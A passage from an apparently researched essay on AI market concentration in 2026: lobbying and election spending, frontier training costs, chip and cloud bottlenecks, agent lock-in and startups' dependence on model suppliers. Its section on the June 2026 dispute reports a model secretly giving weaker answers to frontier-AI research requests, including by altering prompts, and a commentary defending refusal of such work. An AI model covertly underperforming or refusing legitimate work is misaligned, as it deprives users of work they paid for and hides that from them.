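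These cases undermine the hope that ending dominance removes political power, though they don't refute the premise that dominance brings it. Car dealers' influence mostly concerns the sale of cars, so it is narrower than what a dominant AI company might have, but it still affects car buyers.

### What AI companies spent in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog. The companies' own filings total only $5.79 million: $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to different accounting methods.

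Larger technology companies still spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Google regularly spends over $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. These totals cover everything a company lobbies on, including Meta's social networks.

A dominant firm does not always lobby heavily. Nvidia, which has by far the largest share of the AI chip market, spent only $640,000 on lobbying in 2024, when it already dominated that market. It spent $6 million in 2025. Its market share cannot explain the increase. A more likely reason is that it had more to fear from Washington, since export controls were among the subjects it discussed with officials. Small companies are spending more too. Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures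 by More Than 60 Percent* reports that dozens of military AI startups spent over $10 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

### Rivals on opposite sides of an election

AI companies and their investors spent much more on the 2026 midterm elections, mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal races. One super PAC, Leading the Future, wants a single national approach to AI regulation. Its donors include Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Another group, Public First, supports candidates who favour stricter oversight. By September it had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. OpenAI and Anthropic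 both say they are independent of the groups.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results shortly after the vote:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light national regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 (two races not yet called) | 10 of 17 |

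Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. The two networks opposed each other most clearly in a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law, was running. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million to support him, compared with the $8 million Leading the Future contributed to defeat him. But many OpenAI employees objected to Leading the Future's part in the race, and Brockman backed out of a planned donation of another $25 million.

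Money did not buy reliable allies either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do more harm than good, which gave politicians a reason to go against their donors' wishes.

The two networks partly offset each other, but equal spending has unequal effects when one side only needs to block a law. As Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out, AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. His own group's national framework needs 60 votes too, however, and while Congress does nothing, states can keep passing their own AI laws.

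Public First's spending shows that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that all the money was on the side of no regulation. But both networks promote AI and draw most of their money from the technology industry. Opponents of data centre construction, for instance, had no comparable backer, though 43 cities voted to restrict it.

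Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the election, nearly four times as much as the two networks combined. His company xAI is one of several frontier developers, and its market share would not show how much he could spend on politics. Even if many AI companies compete, a few people can still become rich enough, from those companies or other businesses, to outspend whole industries.

### Where the rivals pulled together

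Competing developers also have interests in common. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a deliberate slowdown in AI development and a narrow antitrust exemption so that rivals could discuss slowing down. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's top lobbyist saw no need for an exemption, but that OpenAI was already working with Anthropic and Google on safety. OpenAI still lobbied that quarter on antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Earlier that year, senators had tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

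Companies can have an honest reason to ask for this, since a developer that slows down alone may fall behind the others. But an agreement among the leaders could also protect them from newcomers. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, accused the established companies of trying to shape regulation to suit themselves. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said that his "alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. In October the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", as Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The request met open resistance even though it came from some of the most valuable companies in the world.

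They got further with self-regulation. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord commits the companies to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but creates no new legal requirements. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and acknowledged that the accord's measures might eventually become law. Cohere and other companies outside the group could then have to follow rules that their largest competitors helped write.

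## How many companies can afford to build leading AI models

The second premise is that the AI industry can sustain several independent rivals. A leading model costs billions of dollars to build, and its developer has to earn that money back while competing with other developers for customers. How many companies can do this depends largely on whether customers' spending grows as fast as the cost of keeping up with the leading models.

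### Costly models and cheap copies

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, set out the economic reasons to expect few survivors. A developer pays to train a model once, whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Adapting the model to a particular job, such as reading medical notes, costs much less, and answering one more question costs very little. In late 2024 OpenAI charged a dollar for about 100,000 tokens, the fragments of words in which developers measure text, and this was probably close to its own cost. If training costs $5 billion, a developer with 100 million customers must recover $50 from each, while one with a billion customers needs only $5. The same model can also edit prose, plan holidays and check code, so a company that has trained it for one market has already paid most of the cost of entering the next. (Economists call this an economy of scope.)

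The fixed cost of training a leading model has grown quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that such costs have grown by a factor of about 3.1 a year. At that rate, training a leading model in 2026 would cost about $3.8 billion, excluding the trial runs that developers make before the final one.

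A newcomer with enough money would still have to find data and staff. Google and Meta can train on what people post on YouTube and Facebook, while 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting programs by the time Korinek and Vipra wrote. Developers increasingly train on text generated by other models, which eases the shortage but raises computing costs. Experienced researchers prefer employers with plenty of computing power and talented colleagues. Training new researchers takes years, so a new company usually has to hire experienced ones away from the leading companies by paying them more.

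### Why prices can be low when costs are high

In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra found that companies that had overcome these barriers still faced fierce competition. A year earlier, OpenAI's GPT-4 had been well ahead of every other model, but 16 developers had since surpassed its original version. OpenAI's cost for a given amount of output had fallen by 92% in less than 20 months. Users comparing answers from the two highest-ranked models could be expected to prefer the leader's only about 55% of the time.

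Prices can fall this far because a developer pays for training before its first sale and cannot get the money back by turning customers away. Suppose answering a question costs each of two companies one cent, and one of them charges two cents. The other is better off selling at 1.5 cents than not selling at all, even if this repays little of its training cost, and the first then has a reason to charge 1.4. If customers see no difference between the products, the price falls to one cent and neither company recovers any of its training cost. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market was close to it.

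Investors may finance such losses if they expect profits later. Many digital platforms started this way in the early 2000s. Companies rushed in and lost money for years, until most gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Low prices are therefore weak evidence that a market will keep many sellers, because companies also charge low prices when they are trying to outlast their rivals.

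Some AI developers have already stopped competing to build leading models. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders of Inflection AI and most of its staff, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of frontier models was a major reason for these deals.

AI models lack one of the forces that made social networks concentrated. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up. Data from users can improve a model, which helps the company with the most users. But Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that user data can favour the company that is behind, if extra data soon stops making much difference. They worry more that a leading company could use its own models to speed up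 its research and extend its lead.

### How many developers the market can hold

Some simple arithmetic shows how growing costs can reduce the number of developers even in a growing market. Let *M* be the margin, meaning what customers pay all the leading developers in a year beyond the cost of serving them. Let *F* be what each developer must spend a year to stay at the frontier. If *n* developers share the margin equally, they all survive when:

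*M*/*n* ≥ *F*, or *n* ≤ *M*/*F*

If AI developers together earn a margin of $60 billion before the cost of building their models, and each must spend $10 billion to build a leading model, at most six can cover that cost. If the total margin doubles to $120 billion but the cost per developer triples to $30 billion, at most four can. Korinek and Vipra were unsure whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

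These figures are ceilings, because they assume that the margin stays the same however many developers share it. In practice, each additional rival pushes prices down. The model of competition that Cowgill and colleagues applied to lobbying gives an idea of how much this matters. In that model, *n* firms together earn 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² times what a monopolist would. If the $60 billion is what a monopolist would earn, the results in billions of dollars are:

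| Developers | Total margin | Margin per developer | Left after $10 billion of frontier costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 53.3 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 45.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 38.4 | 9.6 | −0.4 |

In the larger market, where a monopolist would earn $120 billion and reaching the frontier costs $30 billion, three developers would only just break even. A fourth would lose money, so the market supports three instead of six. Under Bertrand competition, where developers compete on price, a second developer with an identical model would eliminate the whole margin, and only one could stay in the long run.

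### The leaders in late 2026

Three developers were well ahead of the others by late 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into an index. Anthropic's model led in November with a score of 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). When the current version of the index came out in late October, no other developer scored above 50.

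The gaps among the three are small. Anthropic's three-point lead was smaller than OpenAI's gain from its latest flagship alone. The ranking also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each held first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at some point in 2026, and the lead changed at least four times. OpenAI began the year just ahead, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. Google led by four points in February, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis found that Anthropic was nearly five points ahead of the next developer in June.

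Google then seemed to be dropping out of contention. In September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) noted that Google had still not released its new flagship model. On 27 October, its best model was still eight points behind Anthropic's. The next day Google announced a model that took first place, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. Anthropic regained the lead within weeks.

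This turnover is good evidence that no company's position is secure yet, but it has involved only the same three companies. Elon Musk's xAI reached third place in a 2024 ranking only 17 months after its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took to show that anyone willing to spend the money could reach the frontier. The amount required has grown a great deal since then.

The three have also kept cutting prices. OpenAI charges 20% less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than for the previous version, and Google's newest model is 25% cheaper per token than the one it released three weeks earlier. They can still earn a margin because their models differ. In October, five companies each had the top model on at least one of the index's nine tests. Meta led one test and Moonshot, a Chinese developer, led another, although both were well behind on the index overall.

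Anthropic's accounts suggest that a leading developer can roughly cover its costs. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which draws on a securities filing, reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, or about 3% of revenue, after an operating profit the previous quarter, and mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power. This result is much better than Bertrand competition would allow, but it leaves little financial slack.

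The same filing lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. This is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so Anthropic needs to grow a lot unless it can spread the payments over decades. Commitments of this size also put newcomers at a disadvantage. Suppliers will reserve capacity years ahead for a customer with $17 billion in quarterly revenue, but a startup would struggle to convince them that it could pay for a similar commitment.

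### Why a cheap copy does not buy a place at the frontier

Frontier models have become more expensive, but capabilities behind the frontier have become much cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents. At the average rate, a service that costs $1 million a year now would cost about $77,000 next year and $6,000 the year after. If a capability's cost fell that quickly and other companies could supply it, no company could keep it scarce for long.

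This is among the best evidence for the second premise, but it concerns the cost of using an existing capability. Creating a new one has become more expensive, because developers keep spending more on each generation of models. A company could therefore get much better at reproducing last year's capabilities and still fall further behind the leading developers.

Falling costs help the leaders too. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, matched the score of the company's previous flagship at about 15% of the cost per task. It also found that OpenAI had made most of the models that offered the best score for their cost, and that Anthropic and Meta had made the rest. A newcomer selling last year's best capability would have to compete with the companies that developed it, which can now provide it cheaply.

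The newcomer would also find it hard to earn enough for the next model. If it always reaches the leader's level a year late, several other companies will have done so too, and competition among them will have removed most of the profit margin. The leader earns its money during the year when nobody else can match its model, and can spend that money on the next one. In October, the best open-weight models, which anyone could download, scored 26 points below the leader.

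Cheap models limit what the leaders can charge for ordinary work. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task on the index, roughly 28 times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol, and scored eight points higher. Kan and colleagues point out that many tasks can't justify that price. A business that uses AI to sort invoices can use a cheap model, but a bank that has to find the flaws in its software before attackers do may need the best one available. A dominant frontier developer would therefore have far more power over the bank than over the other business.

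### Bottlenecks in chips, power and data centres

A company that can pay for a frontier model still has to get the chips, most of which come from Nvidia. Google designs its own chips, and Amazon and Microsoft have been working on theirs. But the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that current AI chips need, according to Akimitsu. Three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A developer that designs its own chip can therefore avoid Nvidia's prices but may still have to wait for capacity at TSMC.

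These suppliers can reduce the number of developers by raising prices or by choosing who gets scarce supplies. In the first example above, if more expensive chips raised the yearly cost of staying at the frontier from $10 billion to $15 billion, the maximum number of developers would fall from six to four. Choosing who gets scarce supplies would determine how the leading developers rank, even if prices stayed the same. Most of these suppliers are abroad, so American antitrust authorities have little power over them.

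Electricity is another obstacle. Akimitsu cites research showing that a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a connection to the grid, up from less than two years in 2008. This delay protects companies whose data centres already have power, since newcomers cannot make up the lost time by spending more.

Few companies own data centres large enough to build leading AI models. Stead and Hobbs reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control most of the world's AI computing capacity. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has the largest single site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of that site's capacity. Chinese developers add to the number of rivals but have much less hardware.

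### Cloud companies that own parts of their customers

The companies that rent computing power to AI developers also own parts of those developers. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have invested in Anthropic. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI insisted that investors in its October 2024 funding round not finance its rivals.

In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received equity, certain consultation and control rights, and in some cases a share of revenue. The developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that these deals could make it harder for developers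 to switch cloud providers, leave other startups short of computing power and engineers, and give cloud companies sensitive information about developers they compete with.

A stake in a rival makes beating it less profitable. Suppose that a cloud company earns $10 from each customer of its own AI model. It also owns 15% of a rival developer, which would have earned $10 from the same customer. Winning the customer is then worth:

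10 − 0.15 × 10 = 8.50 dollars

Now suppose the rival also rents the cloud company's computers, and the cloud company would earn $4 of profit from that rent if the rival served this customer. Winning the customer is then worth only $4.50 to the cloud company. The supply contract weakens the rivalry more than the shares do, although it would not appear in a list of shareholders.

Some of these ties have loosened. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 13,000 public documents about which organisations supply, finance or work with one another. One of these documents, from April 2026, describes the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI as no longer exclusive, though Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology until 2032. Other ties were weaker than they first appeared. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but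 its chief executive later said this was "never a commitment", and by February 2026 the company was reportedly close to investing about $20 billion.

Cen and colleagues also used an algorithm to sort the organisations into groups with many contacts in common. It placed OpenAI with Microsoft, Oracle, AMD and SoftBank, and Anthropic with Amazon and Salesforce. It put Google and Nvidia in separate groups. The market therefore looks more like a contest between a few alliances than between independent firms. Customers still have alternatives, but a quarrel or bankruptcy within an alliance could damage several companies at once.

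The study concludes that these ties are becoming more concentrated, but its figures only partly support this. The best-connected tenth of the organisations accounts for a growing share of the ties, though that tenth contains more organisations as the network grows. The effective number of organisations has also risen, which suggests less concentration. The figures are a poor measure of the leaders' market power because they count reported relationships rather than sales and come from a search that began with 36 model developers.

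### Lock-in through personal agents

Having several rival developers helps customers only if they can switch between them. Businesses that reach models through a service such as OpenRouter can do this easily, and Akimitsu found that no developer had more than 19% of the usage there in July 2026. People who use a chatbot directly find it harder to switch. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's research, notes that they have to learn a new system and that a flat monthly fee discourages them from paying for two at once.

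Personal agents, AI systems that do things like answer email or buy things through their owners' accounts, could make it much harder to switch to another company's AI. In December 2026, OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its agent, Muse, within a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. An agent that has handled someone's affairs for two years has information on which emails matter, which airline they avoid and what they usually spend. A new agent would have to build up this information again and get permission to use each account.

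In the earlier example, a small business would accept terms up to $15 a month worse before switching suppliers, and $5 of that was the cost of switching. If an agent raises the cost of switching to $40, the limit rises by the same $35, to $50 a month.

The supplier has more than tripled its power over the customer without improving its product or eliminating a rival. This also gives companies a reason to charge very little at first and recover the money once people depend on their agents.

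AI could instead make it easier to switch agents. A new agent might copy the old one's records, reconnect the accounts and learn the owner's habits in an afternoon, if the old supplier released the records in a form the new agent could read. Korinek and Vipra suggest common technical standards to help business users switch between models, and personal agents would need similar standards for memories and permissions. A company with a large share of the users has little reason to adopt such standards voluntarily.

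### Whether the technology giants restrain one another

Some people expect the largest technology companies to provide the competition. The legal scholar Nicolas Petit argued in *Big Tech and the Digital Economy* (2020) that companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft each dominate a market of their own but compete hard with one another for new ones. On this view, none of them can safely leave the AI market to the others.

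The history of frontier models gives this argument some support. Microsoft financed OpenAI, and Google and Amazon financed Anthropic while building their own models. Without that money, Anthropic would have struggled to pay for the computing power it needed to catch up. Google's chips provide an alternative to Nvidia's. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it could afford to give its Llama models away, which put pressure on the prices of companies that sell access to models.

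Income from other businesses can also keep more developers at the frontier than the earlier calculation suggests. In the table, a fourth developer loses $0.4 billion a year, but it will stay if having a leading model also protects $1 billion a year of profit from its search engine. A company that makes chips, runs data centres and trains models also has lower costs, because it doesn't pay a separate profit margin at each stage. It may pass some of the saving on to customers.

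However, these advantages favour large technology companies over independent developers. A company that does not need profits from AI may keep its prices below what a specialised rival needs to survive. Even if four or five developers remained, they could all be owned by large technology companies or dependent on them for money.

The giants also compete in many markets at once, which can make them more aggressive or more cautious. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston showed in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (1990) that such companies can sometimes sustain collusion that would collapse in a single market, because a company that undercuts its rivals in one market can expect retaliation in the others. Google, for instance, might hesitate to start a price war in cloud computing if Microsoft could respond with one in office software. The price cuts and changes of leader in 2026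 suggest that companies selling AI models are not yet this cautious.

A startup that wants to rent computing power to build a frontier model would be a customer of Amazon, Microsoft or Google, but also a future competitor of all three. Because they all have this same reason to refuse the startup, even fierce rivalry between them would do little to help it.

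## Whether startups that rent another company's model spread power

The third premise, that startups spread AI's capability into more hands, combines two claims. The first is that startups spread the use of AI. This is plainly true, since companies that have never trained a model sell AI tools to programmers, doctors and law firms that would not have built their own. The second is that startups spread control over AI, so that more people decide what the systems do, who may use them and on what terms. Use can spread without much control, as it does in a restaurant franchise, where thousands of owners may run the restaurants but one company sets the menu and can refuse to renew a franchise.

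### The withdrawal test

One way to tell whether a startup has control is to ask whether it could carry on if its supplier cut off access, raised the price or started selling the same product.

A startup that sells contract-checking software to law firms for $100 a month might pay $40 per customer to rent a model and $45 for everything else, leaving a profit of $15. If the supplier raises its price by more than $15, the startup loses money unless it can charge more or switch. If a rival model does the job equally well for $45, the startup can switch and still make $10. If the supplier cuts off access with four weeks' notice and the startup needs eight weeks to adapt its software to another model, it will have nothing to sell for a month and may not survive.

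Competition from the supplier is harder to survive. If running the model costs the supplier only $10 per customer, providing the same software costs it $55, compared with $85 for the startup. At a price of $80, the supplier would make $25 per customer and the startup would lose $5. However, the supplier already makes $30 per customer by renting out the model, so it would earn less by taking the startup's customers at that price. The startup may therefore be in most danger when it is about to switch suppliers or build its own model, because the supplier would then lose the $30 anyway and no longer have this reason to hold back.

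### A hundred firms and two suppliers

An index of market concentration can miss this dependence entirely. A hundred equal application firms have an HHI of only 100. If 70 of them rent one company's model and 30 rent another's, the index one layer down is:

70² + 30² = 4,900 + 900 = 5,800

The effective number of suppliers is 10,000/5,800, or about 1.7. A customer can choose among a hundred products, but if the larger supplier changes what its model will discuss, 70 of those products may change at the same time.

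Startups can adapt a rented model with their own instructions or further training, but the supplier has already made more fundamental choices, such as what data to train it on. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that the companies that train the original models have much more control over what reaches the public than those that adapt them. If a developer removes a subject from the training data, the model can discuss it only if someone supplies the information later.

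The lower index still overstates the larger supplier's power if its customers can leave. If 60 of its 70 customers could switch within the notice period, the supplier could dictate terms to only the other ten. Once market shares have shown where startups might be dependent, the withdrawal test can show how many of them are.

### What suppliers' contracts allow

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let the company end a contract for any reason or raise its published prices with 30 days' notice. Anthropic may also suspend a customer if serving it would become much more expensive. It need only make reasonable efforts to warn the customer, and it owes nothing for losses the suspension causes. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but a small startup usually has to accept the standard ones.

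The leading developers also differ in how broadly they ban customers from building competing models. In a 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI forbids customers to use a model's output to develop competing AI models, with some exceptions. Anthropic forbids them to use its services to build any "competing product or service". Read literally, Anthropic's wording could cover an application startup once Anthropic sells a similar application.

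Such bans are hard to enforce. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of using networks of fake accounts to copy its model. Elon Musk admitted under oath that xAI had broken OpenAI's terms, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. A determined rival can evade these rules, but a startup that depends on the supplier every day has more to lose if caught.

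### The June 2026 dispute

Anthropic's restriction on AI research, which Konwinski criticised, was a form of withdrawal that customers could not see. The company disclosed it on 9 June 2026 in the original version of its *System Card* (2026), a 319-page safety document for its new model, Claude Fable 5. The model would give weaker answers to requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. Anthropic would not tell users when this happened, although it did tell them when an older model was answering because their request about biology or cybersecurity had been restricted. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original wording, which listed methods such as modifying the user's prompt.

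*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. That figure is a poor guide to the effect on competition, because the few customers who develop frontier models are the ones who might become rivals. The secrecy also made the option of switching providers less useful as a protection, since customers who don't know their answers are worse have no reason to leave. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

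Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers that might lack comparable safeguards. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it hid the restriction because users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a visible one takes longer to build. Within two days of the release, the company apologised and made the restriction visible. It now openly sends flagged requests to an older model or tells the customer why it refused them.

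A startup that wants to train its own frontier model still cannot get Anthropic's best model to help. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, defends this restriction, arguing that Anthropic can legitimately refuse to help others build frontier models, whether its motive is safety, competition or both. The episode is good evidence that public criticism can quickly change how a leading supplier treats its customers, but the critics won only the right to know about the restriction.

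### Suppliers that compete with their customers

Several suppliers and customers in the market for coding assistants have become rivals. The coding assistant Cursor relied mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sold competing tools. By the end of April 2026, Cursor was earning revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*. Its owners nevertheless sold it to SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, for $60 billion in stock. The Decoder suggests that growing competition from Cursor's suppliers made a sale more attractive. When the purchase closed on 14 August, Cursor (2026) said that SpaceX's computing power would help it build stronger models of its own.

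Two weeks later, OpenAI announced it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any new models before then. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", as International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reported.

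This was close to a real withdrawal test, and Cursor looked likely to pass. OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its traffic, and customers could still reach them through their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (Moon, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would provide more computing power for its models in Cursor. On the day of the deadline, OpenAI temporarily extended access without giving an end date. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Engadget, 2026) reports that SpaceX has since renamed the product Grok Build but still offers models from Anthropic and Google in it.

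Most startups would be more vulnerable than Cursor, which had eleven weeks' notice, models of its own, and a new parent company that owned the world's largest AI data centre. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, a smaller coding startup, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with less than a week's notice. Windsurf had to look for capacity elsewhere. The OpenAI deal fell through. By mid-July, Google had hired Windsurf's chief executive, and Cognition, another startup, had bought what was left of the company.

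The sale of Cursor weakens the third premise of the argument for competition because it removed a large independent application company. But xAI gained engineers and customers that could help it catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the sale may strengthen the second premise, that the market can sustain several rival developers.

### When every firm makes the same mistake

Depending on a few models has a drawback even if their suppliers never abuse their position. Suppose the hundred application firms sell software for screening job applicants, and each of the two models behind them wrongly rejects 1 good applicant in 5. Even if the two models' mistakes are unrelated, 1 good applicant in 25 will fail with both models, and so with every firm's software.

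The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing an algorithm can do harm even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. In a simplified version of their model, two employers hire in random order from the same pool, which contains one outstanding applicant. A recruiter recognises her 80% of the time and an algorithm 90%. If the algorithm misses her, it ranks her last, so a second employer using the same ranking misses her too.

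| Method | Employer A's chance of hiring her | Employer B's chance | Chance that either hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses its own recruiter | 48% | 48% | 96% |
| A uses the algorithm, B a recruiter | 54% | 44% | 98% |
| Both use the algorithm | 45% | 45% | 90% |

Each employer does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. If B uses a recruiter, the algorithm raises A's chance from 48% to 54%. If B uses the algorithm, A has a 45% chance with it and 44% without. Both therefore adopt it, and both end up with a worse chance than if they had kept their recruiters. The applicant is also more likely to end up without a job. (The example assumes that recruiters make their mistakes independently. If they share the same prejudices, the old system has less to recommend it.)

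Using different suppliers solves this problem only if their models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. If each question has four options, picking at random among the three wrong ones would produce a match a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the most accurate models made many of the same mistakes even when they came from different companies.

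Models also respond alike to questions that have no right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, and most of the answers compared it to a river or a weaver. Having several independent suppliers may therefore prevent any one of them from dictating terms, but people may still get much the same judgements from all of them.

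### How easily a startup can leave

Defenders of the third premise can reply that switching is often easy, especially through a service such as OpenRouter. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) goes further, proposing a system in which "judge" models assess what thousands of other models do well and a "router" sends each question to the most suitable one. A small developer with an excellent legal model could then get legal questions without persuading anyone to use the model for everything else. Most of the paper's contributors work for Martian, which develops such routers, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

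Besides changing the connection, a startup that switches models has to rewrite instructions that worked well with the old model, test the new one and perhaps get its customers' approval. If this work costs the contract-checking startup $60,000 and it has 1,000 customers, it pays $60 per customer, or four months' profit. It could survive that once, but it would probably accept small price rises from its current supplier to avoid paying it every year.

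Routing could also create a new bottleneck. If most startups used the same router, its owner would decide which models got the work, however many there were to choose from. The owner could favour its own models, as a biased search engine favours some websites over others, so startups would need a choice of routers as well as models.

### Models that nobody can take back

Open-weight models protect a startup more than switching between suppliers does, because the startup can keep running a model it has downloaded even if the developer closes down. It passes the withdrawal test for that model if the licence permits its business, but it has no right to the next version.

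An open model can also protect companies that never use it. Consider again the small business for which a closed AI service is worth $100 a month after paying the bill. If an open model would be worth $80 after the cost of running it, and moving comes to $10 a month, the most that the current supplier can worsen its terms is:

100 − 80 + 10 = 30 dollars

This limit holds even if every closed supplier imposes the same condition. Without the open model, the limit would then be $100. The protection is much weaker for work that open models do badly. If the open model were worth only $10 to the business, the limit would again be $100.

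The power of closed suppliers therefore depends heavily on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. The 26-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index a year later cannot be converted precisely into months, but it leaves closed suppliers with considerable power over customers who need the best model available.

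Running a large open model also takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, which takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most startups would have to rent these chips, so they would still depend on a cloud company. But any cloud company with enough chips can run an open model, whereas a closed model is available only from its developer and its chosen partners.

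### Who makes the open models

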